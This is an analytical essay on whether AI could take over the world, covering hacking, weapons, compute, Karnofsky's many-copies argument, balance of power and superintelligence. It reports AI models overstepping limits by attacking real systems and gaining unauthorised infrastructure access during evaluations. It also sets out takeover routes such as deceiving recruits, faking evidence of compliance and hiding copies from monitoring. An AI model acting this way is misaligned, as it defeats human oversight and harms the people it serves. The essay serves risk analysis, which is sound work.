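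By late 2026, the ability to copy a model was widespread, but copying alone would not keep an AI running for long while people hunted for it. The AI would also have to pay for hardware, hide its activity and move whenever someone found it. These are engineering problems for the AI, but people set the identity checks and transfer limits, and cloud companies could make them much stricter.

### Offensive cyber skill

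Hacking is well suited to current training methods because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described criminals and state-linked groups using AI to assist in cyberattacks, with people still in charge. By July, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, new models had raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Defenders can use those discoveries too, so whether attackers gain depends on who finds each flaw first and how quickly people install the fix.

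During 2026, AI agents also attacked real systems without authorisation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that four Anthropic models reached the open internet during evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. An unreleased research model attacked third parties' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the connection was real. They were also running without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

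OpenAI also had an incident on 19 July. During an evaluation of hacking ability, AI gained unauthorised access to the company's research infrastructure, according to an OpenAI report linked in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026).

These incidents are better evidence about ability than about inclination, since the Anthropic models had been told that their targets weren't real. They show that skills measured in simulations carry over at least partly to the real internet. They don't show that the Anthropic models could have escaped by themselves, because someone had left the connection open. The OpenAI case is stronger evidence of an ability to get past barriers, since a leading AI company has strong reasons to protect its research systems. But OpenAI had already given the AI access to machines inside the company, whereas an outside attacker would have had to break in first.

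Anthropic found the incidents by searching 481 million records of past activity, which suggests that its monitoring had not caught them all as they happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that watches for attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. It also reports that models had exploited several faults in the company's own test environments but had not compromised anything outside them. The attacks on outside systems all came from tests that a single partner company had built.

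None of this comes close to disabling a country's infrastructure, let alone keeping control of it against a government. But lack of hacking skill is the limit on today's systems that has most clearly weakened, and it is almost entirely an engineering limit.

### Scientific skill relevant to weapons

Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, by July 2026 AI had surpassed experts with doctorates on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and people could consistently get around the safeguards.

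Scoring well on such a test is very different from making a weapon. Someone has to obtain materials, operate equipment and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and much of that skill comes from practice. An AI could reduce the number of experiments needed, or run many at once if it had the laboratories, but however intelligent it was, it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

Other barriers depend on human decisions. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders, and the *Singapore Consensus* calls for research on doing this worldwide. Better models won't remove such checks, although they may help people evade badly designed ones. AI has weakened the knowledge barrier much faster than the physical barriers. A human accomplice with a laboratory could supply much of what an AI lacks, so the physical barriers protect better against an AI acting alone than against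 a person using one.

### Access to money and machines

An AI can't spend money or run a factory unless people let it or it finds a way around them. At the beginning of 2026, identity checks were one of the clearest obstacles to AI acquiring resources independently. They may remain one, because they test whether the applicant is a particular legal person, and an AI doesn't become a legal person by getting smarter. It could still get past the checks by paying or deceiving someone who can pass them.

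Meanwhile, people have been voluntarily giving AI more access. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that the use of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that agents operated with increasing autonomy. OpenClaw is a free program that lets an AI agent act on a user's behalf. In early 2026, it and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Leading developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, which could make it hard for human operators to check the oversight.

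Many organisations still hold back from giving agents broad access because they doubt the agents' reliability and security, so this limit depends partly on the others. If agents become more dependable, businesses will have fewer reasons to keep them away from bank accounts and industrial equipment. Engineering progress will therefore tend to weaken a limit that people chose. Bengio and colleagues add that competition puts pressure on companies to loosen restrictions that are costly or slow them down. A serious incident could instead lead companies to tighten restrictions, and the *Singapore Consensus* recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Permissions would be much easier to tighten now than after whole industries depend on agents with broad access.

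### What companies count as dangerous

The leading developers have written frameworks that set out which capability levels would worry them, and they promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches those levels. They revise these frameworks often, but the central levels have stayed recognisable.

| Framework | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | "High": helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, or removes obstacles to large-scale hacking | "Critical": helps experts create dangerous new biological threats, or can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
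| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 version) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly helps capable groups make new types that could do far more damage than Covid-19 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Early-warning thresholds, set below the critical levels | "Critical capability levels", at which a model could bring a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions |

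All three frameworks also cover AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's includes levels for models whose reasoning could help them undermine human control, which is the closest any of the three comes to a test for takeover.

Companies have applied the lower levels to their models for some time. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its "ASL-3" protections, which it had reserved for models that could help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology that July, and in cybersecurity in February 2026. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini models had reached early-warning thresholds for hacking and for weapons of mass destruction.

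A company's decision to treat a model as dangerous may reflect uncertainty more than proof. Anthropic applied its protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established whether the model had crossed the threshold. But models can sometimes recognise a test, which makes a reassuring result less trustworthy.

The levels are also far below the danger threshold. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Humanity could recover from a disaster of that size. And most of the lower levels concern a model's ability to help a human attacker, who already has a body, a bank account and a legal identity. A model can therefore reach one of these levels while lacking the endurance, persistence and access it would need to act alone.

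### From "improving" to "temporary"

The engineering limits all weakened during 2026, though by very different amounts. People who expect AI to become able to destroy the world infer from this kind of progress that today's limits are temporary. This follows only if improvement continues until AI becomes that capable, which past progress alone doesn't establish. Sprinters have been getting faster for more than a century, but that doesn't mean one will eventually run 100 metres in five seconds.

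The obvious objection to that premise is that exponential growth in a finite system has to end. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for another ten years, it would grow about ten-billionfold, and models would complete tasks that take one person nearly 150 million working years. Long before then, the trend would break or the measure would become meaningless. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that investment in AI this year is on track to exceed the annual output of a top-30 national economy. Spending can't multiply many more times before it reaches the size of the world economy. Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow or halt progress before 2030.

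This objection is right that growth will end, but it doesn't establish at what level. Bacteria in a dish also stop multiplying, but only after they have filled it. The risk depends on whether AI will reach the danger threshold before it reaches its ceiling, and Carlsmith's comparison of computer chips with neurons gives some reason to think the ceiling is above human ability.

Nor does a ceiling give much warning. In the standard model of growth towards a limit, the growth rate at any moment is:

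r × (1 − x/K)

Here x is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. When x is a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90 percent of its original value, a slowdown that would be hard to detect in data as noisy as METR's. The rate doesn't fall by half until x reaches half the ceiling. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore evidence that the ceiling is not very close, but we can't use it to distinguish a ceiling ten times today's level from one a thousand times today's level. AI may not follow this curve, and progress could stop abruptly if, for instance, the money ran out.

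In late 2024, news reports described a "scaling wall", as leading companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from training ever larger models on more data. The reports may have been right about diminishing returns from that method, but AI as a whole kept improving. Developers got large improvements from techniques that they apply after initial training, and from letting models use more computing power to work through a problem before answering. Bengio and colleagues add that larger initial training runs also continued to help. This episode is a reason to be sceptical of the next report that AI has hit a limit, though it doesn't guarantee that developers will find a substitute every time.

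If anything, growth has recently sped up. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, and the November figure was shorter still. METR also examined progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

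Scores can stop rising because a test has run out of hard questions, even if AI is still improving. METR acknowledged in January that its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, so a flat score there would have meant little. Stronger evidence of a plateau would be several developers using much more computing power for a new generation of models and getting almost no improvement on tests that still had plenty of room for it. At the present rate, one year without growth would leave the time horizon at a tenth of its expected value, a gap far too large for measurement error to explain. It would also be important to know whether companies were keeping their best models to themselves, because public progress could then appear to stop while private progress continued.

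The closest thing to such evidence so far is Naam's finding that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than performance on tests. The finding shows slower growth, not a plateau, and covers only a few months at two companies. If real-work performance kept improving this slowly for another year or two while test scores rose sharply, that would be good reason to think judgement is a much more durable limit than endurance on checkable tasks. But even if models stopped getting smarter, people could still run more copies of them, run them faster and give them more access.

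## Could AI that is no smarter than people win by numbers and speed?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI with only ordinary human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough copies of it. He left aside why AI would attack and considered only whether an attack could succeed. He compared the AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

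The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Once a company has trained the first AI that can do any job a person could do remotely by computer, it can use the same hardware to run a great many copies. Those copies could work as scientists, programmers or traders, and their earnings would pay for hardware to run more copies. They could also look for ways to run each copy on less hardware. Karnofsky thinks the population of copies could quickly reach billions, with an economy of its own at least as big as the human one.

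To turn on humanity, the copies would first need a place where people couldn't shut them down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They could recruit people through deception, threats or genuine promises, and have them rent servers and buy property. Or they could break into their own company's systems and fake evidence that they were still doing their jobs. From there they would develop weapons, infiltrate computers around the world and build or seize military equipment until they could overpower everyone else.

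### How many copies?

The size of the population follows from a simple formula:

N = C / (r × T)

C is the number of computing operations used in training, r is the number of operations per second needed to run one copy at a human's pace, T is how long the copies run, in seconds, and N is the number of copies. Karnofsky's notes give 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 per second for running. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so:

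10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

That is about 300 million copies running non-stop for a year. It is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain as a guide to how much computing human-level AI might need. He assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that the training run is ten times larger than the report's projection for 2036. Without these two changes, which both raise the number of copies, the calculation gives 3 million. Karnofsky argues that under the report's central assumptions, human-level AI would arrive later, after an even larger training run, so there would be more copies than he assumed.

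Companies rarely publish these numbers for their best models, so an update has to rely on outside estimates. Among training runs whose size Epoch AI lists as known, Grok 4's is the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 training operations and 1.3 trillion active parameters for a leading model of 2026, possibly Anthropic's Mythos 5. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any given piece of text. Models read and write in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. Producing one takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or 2.6 × 10^12 operations for this model.

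The hardest number to estimate is how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives two estimates. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day.

| Case | Training operations | Tokens per second to match one person | Operations per second per copy | Copies for a year |
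|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's 2036 example | 10^30 | not used | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 2026 model, at the speed of human thought | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8.3 | 2.2 × 10^13 | 1.9 million |
| 2026 model, low estimate of tokens per task | 1.3 × 10^27 | 28 | 7.2 × 10^13 | 570,000 |
| 2026 model, high estimate of tokens per task | 1.3 × 10^27 | 278 | 7.2 × 10^14 | 57,000 |

The estimates in the lower three rows assume that chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it, which is probably too optimistic. They leave out the computing needed to read long documents and assume that a 2026 model uses about as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did. They also count each copy as equal to one person, which is true only for tasks that AI can already do. On the other hand, a copy that runs nonstop works as many hours as nearly five full-time employees.

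Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run each copy falls within the range for 2026. Nearly all the difference comes from the training run, which is about 770 times larger in his example. If human-level AI arrived after a training run of roughly today's size, the initial number of copies would be closer to the population of a city than to that of the United States. Larger training runs would raise the number only slowly, because they produce larger models that need more computation to run. Nesov expects a 2028 model to use 15 times as much training computation and six times as many active parameters, which would allow only 2.5 times as many copies.

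Companies also have far more hardware than they use for one training run. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 7 million digital workers on the chips it used to serve customers, with a 90 percent range of 400,000 to about 300 million. Even 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. These digital workers could not take over anything, however, because there were too many jobs that none of them could do. Karnofsky's argument about numbers applies only once AI has human-level ability.

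Companies now get better answers from newer models by letting them compute for longer on each question, which reduces the advantage AI gets from numbers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can do only 1 percent as many tasks. The first human-level AI might even cost more than the people it could replace, in which case it couldn't pay for its own expansion. These limits might not last long, because Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a hundredfold disadvantage would disappear in between eight months and just over two years.

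Copies that did make money would still need to find chips to buy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows roughly tenfold. AI could outbid other customers, but the supply of chips would still limit it. Each copy would also earn less as the number of copies grew, since 100 million new programmers would drive down the price of programming. Reducing the computing power each copy needs therefore looks like a faster way to reach billions of copies than buying hardware, and it depends on how good AI is at AI research.

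### What speed and shared knowledge add

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagines a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appearing, all thinking ten times as fast as we do, and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. These geniuses are more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, so his conclusion doesn't directly apply to AI that is no smarter than people, but his point about speed does.

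The speed figure reflects how current models perform. According to *Counting AGIs*, which compares several such estimates, Amodei was thinking of models that read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds.

Running copies faster means running fewer of them, so multiplying the maximum number of copies by the maximum speed counts the same chips twice. Chips that could run 1.9 million copies at human pace could run about 190,000 at ten times that pace, or 19,000 at a hundred times, and somewhat fewer in practice because serving each copy faster uses the chips less efficiently. Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would do the work of at least tens of millions of people, much more than the table's estimate for a 2026 training run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, reaches a similar scale by the end of 2027, with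 about a million copies thinking 50 times faster than people, but it assumes large gains in efficiency first.

A few fast copies can still be more useful than many slow ones, because some work has to be done in order. If a fraction s of a project can't be divided, then n workers can speed it up by a factor of at most:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

When s is 5 percent, a million copies finish only about 20 times sooner than one, so a year's project takes 18 days. If every copy also thought 50 times faster, the project would take about nine hours. That assumes nobody has to wait for an experiment, a delivery or a reply from a person, but a real attempt to seize power would involve a lot of waiting. Speed would help most when AI was reacting to people. If a government took a day to agree on how to respond to an attack, an opponent thinking 50 times faster would have the equivalent of 50 days to plan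 its next move.

Copies also start with the same skills. Training another surgeon takes years, but once an AI has learned something, a company can make as many copies of that AI as its hardware allows. Epoch AI adds that if millions of digital workers could learn from their separate experiences and share the results, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Current models are bad at learning on the job, so this advantage is mostly still to come.

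### A million workers are not a million times one worker

No company has ever had to absorb a million new employees in a week. One that did would have to decide what they should all do, stop them from duplicating one another's work, and combine the results. That is manageable for a million drones watching a city, but much harder for a million analysts or engineers. Many products also need physical prototypes, trials and regulators' approval, which an enormous design team wouldn't speed up much. And the company might have only a year or so before competitors had similar AI.

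There are ways around some of these problems. Scientific research may divide up better than most office work, copies could manage other copies, and organisations that have used weaker AI for years would have had time to adapt. But early evidence suggests that the returns diminish quickly. The investor Tunguz reports that in OpenAI's use of its own AI, a fortyfold rise in spending on computing produced only three times as many hours of work. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. If the same relationship held at much larger scales, a million times as much computing would produce about 60 times as much work. A single comparison at one company can't support such a long extrapolation, but it is a good reason not to treat the table's figures as a count of workers.

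Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n copies each estimate something, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between copies' errors is 0.5, a million copies are worth about two independent advisers. Giving copies different information or additional training would help, and Amodei expects groups of them to specialise. Even so, every copy that checked a plan might miss the same flaw, and a defender who found a way to fool one copy could probably fool most of the others.

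These objections seriously weaken the idea that 300 million copies would be as formidable as 300 million skilled people, but they weaken Karnofsky's conclusion much less, because a takeover might need far fewer. Around 1900, Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India with fewer than 200,000 Europeans living there. Indian soldiers and officials did most of the work, and Cortés had relied on local allies in Mexico in the same way. This history also counts against Karnofsky's claim that a hostile population of roughly our size would by itself threaten civilisation. The British ruled despite being outnumbered, and people might also be able to control AI that outnumbered them, so long as they kept control of the weapons and the power supply.

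### Switching them off

AI runs on machines that people own, and five companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The largest known AI data centre, which serves Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. Nobody could hide a building like that, and cutting off its electricity would stop every copy of an AI running there.

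Karnofsky thinks a modest amount of safe property could hold a huge population of AIs. Based on Epoch AI's figures and the table's assumptions about tokens, the largest data centre could run between about 230,000 and 8 million copies at human pace. A hidden site drawing 10 megawatts, as much as roughly 8,000 American homes, could therefore run between 2,000 and 70,000. That would be plenty for a formidable criminal organisation or intelligence agency, but it is far fewer than the populations Karnofsky's argument starts from. Lower running costs would raise the number.

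So with today's hardware, AI could hide a small population of copies, but a huge one would be noticed. Karnofsky's main scenario avoids this problem because people create the huge population themselves. Businesses adopt AI because it is profitable, and the copies behave well for years while they spread through companies, robots and perhaps weapons. The headquarters then only has to coordinate copies that are already widespread. People could still switch them off, but by then doing so might halt hospitals, food deliveries and the armed forces.

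Governments might also provide the headquarters without being deceived. If the United States and China each saw the other's AI as a threat to its survival, they could house their own AI at secret sites with independent power supplies and defences against missiles and hackers. The Soviet Union built closed cities for its nuclear programme for similar reasons. A site designed to stop enemies from shutting AI down would also make it harder for anyone else to do so. This route doesn't require a population of hundreds of millions, and it seems more plausible than AI secretly buying land.

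Karnofsky thinks that cautiously allowing only a few copies of human-level AI could be worse in some ways than allowing many. With so much computing power available and so few AIs competing for it, a single escaped copy could multiply rapidly. He borrows an image for this from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The hardware does seem to be there, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading companies. But most of those chips are already in use, and the escaped copy would have to pay the market price for them or steal them from owners who might notice, so multiplying would be harder than the image suggests.

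### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, perhaps no single system could defeat all the others. The distribution of hardware gives this some support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Computing power used |
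|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

OpenAI used 28 percent of this total, so AI that controlled that share would still have faced rivals with two and a half times as much.

Karnofsky answers that if the AIs side with one another, the balance between companies is irrelevant, and the outcome would depend on the total strength of AI compared with that of humanity. Amodei thinks a balance could fail even without such an alliance. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the same flaw could appear in all of them at once, and the cost of training might leave the world with only a few underlying models. A small number of hostile AIs might also succeed against a larger number of friendly ones if some new weapon is much easier to use than to defend against.

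AIs with the same flaw are not necessarily allies, though. Two systems that both want power have an obvious reason to fight over it, just as human conquerors have usually fought each other. Copies of the same model could probably predict one another well, but models from different companies would have to establish trust while their owners watched for attempts to do so. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could simply email each other, but investigators could read those emails, or pose as an AI that wanted to join the plot and ask for details.

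The balance-of-power objection is therefore strong if a single company's AI acts alone while others are at a similar level. It is weaker if one developer gets far ahead, or if most AI comes from the same few models. A war between evenly matched AIs also might not be good for people. The Aztecs' neighbours helped the Spanish defeat a hated rival, then came under Spanish rule themselves.

### Would early attempts give enough warning?

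A large conspiracy is hard to keep secret. If each of n copies has an independent chance p of doing something that exposes the plot, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The large numbers that make AI powerful would also make a plot harder to hide. If each of a million copies independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the plot away, the chance of exposure would be more than 99.99 percent. But identical copies may not behave independently. If the model reliably waits for a good opportunity, nearly all its copies will wait, and the risk of exposure could be much lower.

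Karnofsky expects some warnings but doubts that they would be enough. Before a revolution, most people who want to overthrow the government avoid isolated, hopeless attacks, then quickly join in large numbers once they think they can win. He predicted that individual AIs would sometimes get caught stealing, lying or exploiting security holes, and that people would keep using AI anyway. The incidents of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. When Anthropic found that its models had attacked real systems, it improved its monitoring and kept developing and selling AI.

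That was a reasonable response to incidents that did little harm, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to an obvious attempt to seize power. An AI takeover would also threaten nearly everyone, unlike a revolution, which divides a society, so governments would have an unusually strong reason to cooperate. But they would first have to agree that they were facing an attempted takeover and not another software fault. Agreeing would be hardest early on, when AI had done little damage and shutting it down would still cause relatively little disruption.

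## What would abilities far beyond human add?

Karnofsky's argument requires only a great many copies of AI with ordinary human skills. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made an older argument about how capable each system is. They argue that human ability covers a narrow band on a very long scale, so AI that reaches the bottom of the band will soon pass the top. They also argue that a large enough lead in ability gives whoever has it power over everyone else.

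Yudkowsky illustrates the first part with a scale of intelligence that starts with a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, with plenty of room beyond them. Most people picture a much shorter scale, with the idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. AI might take decades to get from mouse to chimpanzee and then pass both humans within months.

Like Carlsmith's comparison of chips with neurons, MIRI's *The Problem* gives reasons to think intelligence can go well beyond Einstein's. Evolution could not keep enlarging the human brain, because a birth canal wide enough for a bigger head would have made it hard to walk upright. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Humans are also bad at some skills that scientists constantly need, such as mental arithmetic. None of this shows that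 AI will move through the range of human ability quickly.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Chess has the best records, because players have numerical "Elo" ratings. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program had reached about 800 by 1957, though that figure is uncertain, and in 2006 Rybka reached 2902, above any human. Programs therefore took 49 years to cross the human range, gaining an average of 43 points a year. They then gained an average of 47 points a year until 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. With a rating 676 points above Carlsen's peak, that program would be expected to score 98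 percent of the available points in games against him at his best, though the comparison is rough because people and programs mostly earn their ratings against separate opponents.

Chess programs kept improving past the human level, as MIRI says, but they took a long time to cross the range of human ability. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, found that programs crossed that range slowly in other games too.

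| Field | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

*Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* recounts finding the narrow-band argument very convincing, and thinking the data supported it, until Grace's figures suggested otherwise.

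MIRI describes Go differently, saying that in about a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Both descriptions are accurate, because Go programs played at amateur level for decades and then crossed the professional range very quickly. Chess programs took longer to cross the top of the human range. A chess computer called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, 23 years before Rybka.

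How quickly AI passes human level also depends on whether we time the research or only the training. AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program, started with no knowledge of how people play and was better than any of them after three days, but researchers had needed half a century to find a method that could do that. If dangerous AI arrived in the same way, it might pass through human level during one training run, before anyone had used a human-level version. However, AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself in a game where the rules settle who has won, and nobody can run millions of exact copies of an election or a war.

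### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a better test than Go because it is part of science, and mathematicians can't reach its frontier just by beating an opponent. AI also crossed the human range much faster in mathematics than in Go. Five years ago, AI systems struggled with primary-school word problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). In mid-2025, two companies' models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt still gave olympiad gold as a reasonable baseline for what AI could do (Epoch AI, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*).

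By August an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports in *1st August 2026* that each solution cost less than $2,000. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, 63 percent of them full solutions. One paper concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of interest lie on a single line, where a quantity called the real part equals 1/2. The October paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any such limit below 1. Forty-five days later Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

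djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. An older estimate gives a sense of how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, which makes the chance of resolving one within t years:

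1 − 2^(−t/100)

Over half a year, this rate comes to 0.35 percent, so we would expect about a third of a problem from a list of 100. The actual number was about 90 times higher. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would come close to explaining a gap that large.

djbinder's figures suggest that AI can do more than find counterexamples by searching through a huge number of candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade. The models also did more than rearrange existing work in one area. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

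Even in mathematics, AI's success was uneven. OpenAI's model made progress on roughly one in eleven of the approximately 4,000 problems it tried. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build anything. The same generation of models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

The record as a whole supports a weaker version of the narrow-band claim. AI doesn't stop at human level, and it can now go from the level of a gifted student to beyond the best professionals in under two years. It might cross the range of human ability that quickly in some fields and take many years in others, as it did in chess, so there may never be a single moment when AI passes human ability in general.

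### From ability to power

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not rule the world. It may not have wanted to, but it also had few bombs at first, which would not have been enough to occupy the Soviet Union.

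The classic example of such an advantage is humanity's lead over chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same general structure. A few hundred thousand chimpanzees are left in the wild, and their survival depends on the decisions of more than eight billion humans. We gained this power over them without a war, by becoming able to do things they couldn't understand, let alone prevent.

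This comparison shows that a lead in intelligence can end in total domination, but not how quickly. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and spent roughly 96 percent of that time without farming. People became powerful by passing on what they had learned over thousands of generations. A person who grew up alone in a forest would pose little threat to chimpanzees. AI would have a head start, because it can already read most of what people have written down. But unlike chimpanzees, we are building the potential rival ourselves, and we control its electricity supply.

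The most intelligent people, such as Einstein, seldom run countries or command armies, which is a difficulty for the argument that much greater intelligence would bring great power. Someone who thinks human intelligence spans only a narrow range can answer that Einstein was only slightly more intelligent than everyone else, so his example doesn't show what a much larger lead would do. That answer is less convincing if the human range is wide, as the chess record suggests, because large differences in ability would then have existed all along without giving the most able people much power. However, general intelligence may not resemble skill at chess, and no human genius could think thousands of times faster than a government.

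### Faster thought and slow experiments

MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than normal. Every week they would do about 200 years' worth of thinking. MIRI expects them to win a conflict because they would have better technology, just as a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one.

But the technology of the past thousand years took more than thought. People had to mine ores, build instruments and find out which ideas failed. The time a project takes can be written as:

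T = H/s + n × d

Here H is how long people would spend thinking about the project, s is how many times faster the AI thinks, n is the number of experiments that must be done one after another, and d is the length of each. Suppose it needs five years of thought and 60 experiments of a month each, for a total of ten years. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster does the thinking in under five hours. The experiments still take five years, so the project finishes only twice as fast.

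MIRI accepts that tests are a bottleneck, and compares them to the queue at a shop, which a car 100 times faster wouldn't shorten. But it argues that clever people find ways to need fewer tests. Google's programmers try several designs a day because trying them is cheap, while the designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because each launch is expensive. An AI for which every test was slow could plan every project as carefully as a space probe. In the example above, cutting the experiments from 60 to six would shorten the project to six months. The AI could also shorten each experiment by working on very small machines or microorganisms.

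How far n can fall depends on how well existing knowledge predicts the result. Probe designers can trust their simulations because physicists understand orbits extremely well and engineers have spent decades testing the materials. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can do in minutes what used to take a laboratory months or years, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. A superintelligence could probably extract far more than we have from published experiments, but it would still have to take any relevant measurements that nobody had taken.

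In the mathematical results, AI outperformed humanity with no experiments to slow it down, but gained very little power. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow once people, or AI, understand the new ideas. Pure thought could bring power much sooner in cryptography, since codes protect money and military communications. Willison mentions that Anthropic had recently spent $100,000 using Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses.

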